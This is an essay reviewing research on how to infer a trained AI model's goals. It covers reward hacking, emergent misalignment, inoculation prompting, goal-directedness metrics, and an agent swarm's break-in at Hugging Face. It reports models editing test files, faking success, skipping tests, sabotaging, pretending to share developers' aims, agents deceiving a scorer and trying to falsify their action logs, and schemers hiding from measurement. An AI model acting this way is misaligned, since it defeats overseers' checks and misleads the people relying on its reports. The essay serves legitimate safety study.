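Others expect a model's motives to come mostly from characters it learned in pretraining, by predicting human text. On this account, later training mainly selects and refines one of those characters. Mallen and Shlegeris agree that pretraining still strongly influences current models, but expect its influence to decline as developers use more training by reward. That seems right if the motives from pretraining earn less reward than the alternatives, but the odds formula implies that more training will not necessarily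 weaken motives that earn the same reward.

These positions are partly compatible, since a model could get its character from pretraining and many of its habits from reward. Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes the misalignment of current models as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

Mallen also thinks that selection in training may not be the main influence on the motives of more advanced models. A model that can reason at length about its own aims might change them, and he has suggested that this could matter most. Models that share memories or exchange messages could also influence one another's aims, much as human culture has given people ambitions that selection among their ancestors doesn't explain. He considers today's models too unreliable over very long tasks for this to have gone far. If he is right, even a perfect account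 of which behaviour training rewards could stop predicting a model's motives once the model is in use.

### The same cheating with different consequences

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. It is a good case for checking how much we can infer about a model from rewarded behaviour, because researchers can reward the same cheating under different conditions and then see how the models behave in other situations.

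In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, a result they called emergent misalignment. This gives some support to the view that motives come from characters, because a malicious character would do all of these things.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended this work to reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or in synthetic training documents, then trained the models on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where these cheats earned a reward. The models that learned to cheat also attempted sabotage, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers'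 aims.

The researchers also told a model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but less misalignment followed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction as substantial.

Training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference just from knowing which code earned the reward. One explanation is that an obedient assistant would not cheat if it thought its users objected, but might if they approved. Permission would then let a model earn the full reward without becoming disobedient. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, the developers' intended motive would do as well in training as competing motives.

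### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two papers published a month earlier had introduced this technique, called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then tended to use both Spanish and capitals on other questions. But if every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when the instruction was absent, though often still in capitals.

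The training answers were the same with and without the instruction. When the instruction was included, a model that always uses Spanish and one that uses Spanish only when told to would both give the right answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training has less to change in the model as a whole.

They also found that the instruction has to describe the unwanted trait. When they trained a model on insecure code, telling it that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Telling it that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded prompt with no mention of errors did not. In another experiment, they first taught a smaller model to associate certain names with certain styles, such as Alice with capital letters. Prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had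 learned them.

A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in four settings, with little loss of the abilities the models were meant to learn. One prompt asked for code that would pass the given tests but fail on other inputs. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards.

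A model's behavior can differ almost completely between training and later use. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on number puzzles in which they could change the file that checked their answers. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included a sentence hinting at this loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed it. Each model's weights were the same in both cases, so a claim about how often it cheats has to specify the prompt.

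### Behaviour that returns with the right prompt

The ordinary tests in these studies may miss some bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers like code, the share rose to 22.3%.

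They then used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models trained on this dataset gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as those answers. Inoculation worked well in nine of the ten copies when there was no system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. But those nine copies identified as Hitler almost every time when the inoculation prompt was put back.

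A different prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", had no effect on some of the copies but made others identify as Hitler 90% of the time. As with BERT, the copies shared a training recipe and differed only in random seed. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten copies identified as Hitler in at most 1% of their answers, so that test provided very little information about how a particular copy would respond to other prompts.

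These experiments mostly trained models on answers that something else had written, while training by reward uses a model's own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt then produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled it no longer produced any misaligned answers. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B, so we can't assume that training by reward avoids the problem.

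Developers already rely on inoculation to some extent. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic used it in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They tried replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type. In their main experiments, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after an ordinary form of inoculation, but no more than 8% after theirs. They conclude that their method leaves the harmful behaviour in the model but hides it behind an input that users can't normally enter.

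### Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result

Researchers outside Anthropic have found cheating much easier to produce than broad misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic study with four openly available models, using competitive programming problems with three built-in ways to cheat. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the experiment.

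Misalignment was less consistent. In runs where models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents, misalignment scores averaged across evaluations ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one evaluation, which tested whether a model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the same small model did so 65% and 39% of the time, but neither scored above 10% on any other evaluation in the average. Some of the increase may have been unrelated to cheating, since a version of the model that could not cheat also became slightly more misaligned.

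Golechha and colleagues also tried six framings with that model, including requests to cheat and requests not to. It learned to cheat with all six, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. The framing affected misalignment somewhat, but much less clearly than in Anthropic's experiments.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found almost no broader misalignment in two models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of these tasks and let the models discover the cheats for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it cheated. Both models' scores on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations stayed near zero, except on one evaluation where Kimi had done badly before training.

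The researchers even tried to make misalignment more likely by telling an already trained model that cheating was terrible. Cheating briefly became less frequent and then returned, but the model still showed no sign of wider misalignment after about 50 more training steps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating against instructions always gives a model a malicious character.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. A general drive for reward should have improved the models' scores wherever they could exploit the reward, but the gains were uneven and largest on tasks similar to those in training. In one maze task, a model could find the reward function by searching the files. It rarely searched, but when it did, it found the function and exploited it. These results fit Turner's view better than the view that current models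 generally seek reward, although Yudelson and Ivanov warn that longer or more varied training might produce a stronger drive.

Several differences could explain why Anthropic found more misalignment. Anthropic used different models and training tasks, and in some runs it taught the models about reward hacking through documents, which may have led them to connect cheating with bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov note that the documents can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also found misalignment when it described the cheats only in the prompt. Their own two models are not simply immune to misalignment, since they become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples.

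### What the equilibrium predicts well

In all three studies, the behaviour that earned the most reward was a good predictor of what the models would do on the training tasks. If a cheat was available and the models found it, they usually learned to use it, even when the prompt prohibited it. The prediction also holds to some extent on new tasks that resemble the training tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated more than the untrained versions on several kinds of programming task that were not in their training.

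A developer can make this kind of prediction without knowing the model's motive. If a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all exploit a faulty test, she can expect the exploit whichever one she has. She can then correct the test or change the reward. The prediction becomes less reliable as new inputs differ more from the training inputs, because motives that led to the same behavior in training may then lead to different behavior.

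Even on the training tasks, training may end before a model finds the best-rewarded behaviour. When Golechha and colleagues taught GPT-OSS models about the cheats only through documents, neither the 20-billion-weight nor the 120-billion-weight version learned to use them. Both learned to use them when the training prompt also described the cheats. The rewards were the same in both setups, so a prediction based only on the best-rewarded behaviour would have been wrong about the runs without the description.

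A model's behavior can also reverse before training settles. One of Golechha and colleagues' larger models learned to cheat and then stopped. In some longer runs, the reward fell almost to zero before the model learned to cheat again. Anyone who tested such a model at the low point would have concluded that it didn't cheat.

In Yudelson and Ivanov's study, GPT-OSS discovered that it could replace the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success. This worked on every task in one large set, but it was not the model's most common way of cheating when training stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have become so with more training. Kimi never discovered how to cheat on one set of software repairs, although GPT-OSS cheated on them by changing the test program's settings to skip every test.

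## What evidence would show that a trained model has a particular goal?

A claim about a model's goal adds to an equilibrium prediction only if it helps us predict what the model will do in situations its training didn't cover. Suppose a coding model has learned to edit the file that tests its code, because this makes every test pass. We can predict from its training that it will edit the file on similar tasks. If we also claim that it is trying to get reward, we should be able to predict what it would do if it could no longer edit the file.

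An experimenter can test whether a model has a particular goal much as a biologist disturbs the sex ratio to see how one mother responds. She can block the model's usual route to the reward, or leave the route open but stop it from leading to the reward. She can also give the model an unfamiliar kind of task to see whether the same goal explains its behavior.

| Description of the model | The test file is locked | Editing the file no longer raises the reward | A new task has a different loophole |
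|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | Looks for another way to raise the reward | Stops editing it | Looks for the loophole |
| Has a habit of editing test files | Goes back to ordinary coding | Keeps editing it | Does the task normally |

These forecasts depend on the model noticing the change and being able to respond. A reward-seeker that can't find a second loophole will look just like a model with a habit. A schemer is even harder to identify, because it would match the reward-seeker in every column as long as it thought it was still in training.

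It also helps to write down the forecasts before running the test. Almost any behaviour fits some goal if we choose the goal afterwards.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares two predictions of an agent's choices, one based on the assumption that the agent is pursuing a certain goal and the other on the assumption that it chooses at random. The goal is represented by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

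Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes the right way 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which gives the method its name. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. In this case, each such policy heads for the cheese with some fixed probability.
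3. Pick the policy that best predicts the real mouse. It heads for the cheese with probability 0.8.
4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. This is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss would score ln 0.5, or −0.69.
5. Subtract the second score from the first. The mouse's MEG for cheese is 0.19.

In general, if D is the decision, S is what the agent observes, n is the number of options, and q ranges over the policies from step 2, then

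MEG = max over q of E[ln q(D | S) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the agent actually does. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

We can apply the same calculation to Fisher's mothers by treating each birth as a choice between a son and a daughter, with grandoffspring as the utility. When the population's sex ratio is even, knowing this goal does not help predict a mother's choices, so every mother has a MEG of 0. Grafen still counts every mother as a maximizer at this ratio. These results are compatible because Grafen requires only that a mother could not do better, while a high MEG requires her behaviour to be evidence of the goal.

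If the young are 40% male, a mother who has only sons scores 0.69 per birth, whether she is choosing the scarcer sex or has inherited a fixed tendency to have sons. Varying the ratio separates the two cases. If the young are 40% male in half of all seasons and 60% male in the rest, a mother who always has sons picks the scarcer sex half the time and scores 0, while a mother who switches to whichever sex is scarcer still scores 0.69.

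### Two goals with the same score

The same problem arises with a trained model if we measure it only on its training data. Imagine a simplified version of the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the coin is always at the right-hand end. After training, the agent always goes right. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end both predict this perfectly, so both score 0.69.

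Now suppose that we put the coin on the left in some levels and the agent still always goes right.

| Levels with the coin on the left | MEG for reaching the right-hand end | MEG for getting the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

The formula is the same in every row, and only the choice of levels separates the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the range of situations used to compute it. They suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might keep predicting behaviour when the situation changes, but they leave this to future work.

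They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the agent's MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its MEG for the distant one. This makes schemers hard to detect with this measure. A schemer that can affect its long-term power during training only through the reward it earns will seem at least as directed toward reward as toward power. To detect the scheming, we would have to give it a way to gain power that didn't involve reward, and see whether it took it.

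Success on an easy task is also weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area for an agent that moved optimally around a small grid. The agent's MEG for the true reward fell because more policies could now do well. A narrower goal, reaching only the nearest target squares, predicted its moves better, even though every target square gave the same reward.

These experiments were small, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If she counts a model's own actions as outcomes, any model that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function favours exactly those actions. Measuring how directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

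### Failing to try or failing to succeed

An agent may also score poorly because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

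GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five toy blocks, which the models handled through text commands. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task that only required estimating one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time.

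Suppose two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so current models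 may behave differently.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks (measuring, planning, building, and a combination of these) and on a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model, although all the tasks involved blocks.

But this method measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and a low score doesn't show what the model is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be careless about the tower or could be following one of these other aims. An experimenter could try to distinguish these explanations by designing the task so that taking extra measurements makes it shorter.

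### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that something other than the stated goal was influencing a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. They then rotated, reflected or transposed the maze, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so it had not simply learned a habit such as moving right.

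In another maze, the model needed a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal square. It collected the key and reached the square in all 100 runs. Taken alone, this result looks like strong evidence that the model was pursuing the goal square and collected the key only to get there.

The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key about 67% of the time. A model whose only goal was to reach the goal square would have no reason to prefer either path, so a preference between them can reveal a separate influence on behaviour.

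These results fit a mixture of motives better than a single goal. The model usually reached the square, but it also seems to have had a mild tendency to go toward keys. It could have learned this from stories and games where keys are valuable, although the experiment doesn't show where the tendency came from. The maze with the locked door could not have revealed it, because both motives led to the same moves in that maze.

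Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information such as the position of the goal from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help explain mistakes, since a model may go to the wrong square because its internal map has the goal in the wrong place. However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To show that the map guides the model's moves, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the moves change.

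### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

Outside the laboratory, investigators may have only a record of what a model did and wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems when hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

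About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test problems, as one might first assume.

This conclusion rested on about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to these records, the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got an answer and reject it if they had cheated. Many were also confident that their problems were impossible to solve legitimately. Given these beliefs, stolen answers would have been of little use to them, but information about the scorer would have been valuable.

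The agents' belief about the scorer was false, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Someone who knew only the real scoring rule could not have explained the attack, since the agents could have submitted the answers they had. So to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, we also need to know what it believes about its situation.

The agents' other behavior supports the same conclusion. Many could not get a passing score in the usual way, by solving their problems, and then tried several different ways to deceive the scorer. We would expect this if they were pursuing a passing score and not just repeating one familiar trick.

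It is less clear whether each agent wanted a passing score for itself or for the group. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own problems but would give the others useful information. This is weak evidence that they would sacrifice their own scores for others, because many of them had little of their budget left and other agents had recruited them for that reason. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already lost its chance of passing. The investigators found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. But the agents also sometimes came into conflict, so we shouldn't assume that the whole group had the unity of purpose that Okasha requires.

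### How far the records can be trusted

The agents' written reasoning was probably more candid than their messages or recorded actions. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, though they are not sure. Even candid reasoning may leave out some causes of an agent's behaviour.

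The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This is a serious weakness in a study of motives, because a credulous analyst tends to accept whatever reason an agent gives. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time, but he doubts that this will remain true.

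The investigators could not run further tests on the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. It was an internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents. With access to it, the investigators could have told new copies that the scorer checked only the answer. If they were right about the motive, most of those copies should have submitted the answer and left Hugging Face alone.

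Wijk and colleagues describe their answers as preliminary. Their account of the motive convincingly explains the agents' behaviour that week, because it fits both what the agents wrote and what they did, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what the same model would do elsewhere. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR has proposed that future investigations cover both questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

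### Are goals only a useful description?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system well, and someone has to choose that model.

They illustrate this with the mouse, which may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always describe a goal in more detail, and we can't determine from the mouse's behaviour so far how detailed the description should be. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole. The mouse then ends up in the same place whichever way it goes, so we can't distinguish random movement from perfect pursuit of the black hole.

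Their objection becomes more serious when agents influence one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so we can't interpret its move without knowing what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable. The same difficulty arises with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which gave one another tasks and changed their plans in response to messages.

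A defender of goal attributions can accept that these are as-if goals and that a researcher chooses how to describe them. But whatever description she chooses may fail to predict what the agent does in a new case. Before researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, "it wants the coin" and "it runs to the right" described the agent equally well. After they moved it, the agent often behaved as only the second description predicted. Likewise, we can find out whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese by offering it another.

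This reply seems right but incomplete. It is reasonable to use a description that keeps predicting new cases, even if a more detailed one might do as well. Some differences between descriptions will never affect what the model does, and a developer can safely ignore those. But she needs to worry about differences that would show up only in situations she hasn't tested or can't test safely, such as a real opportunity for the model to disable its oversight.
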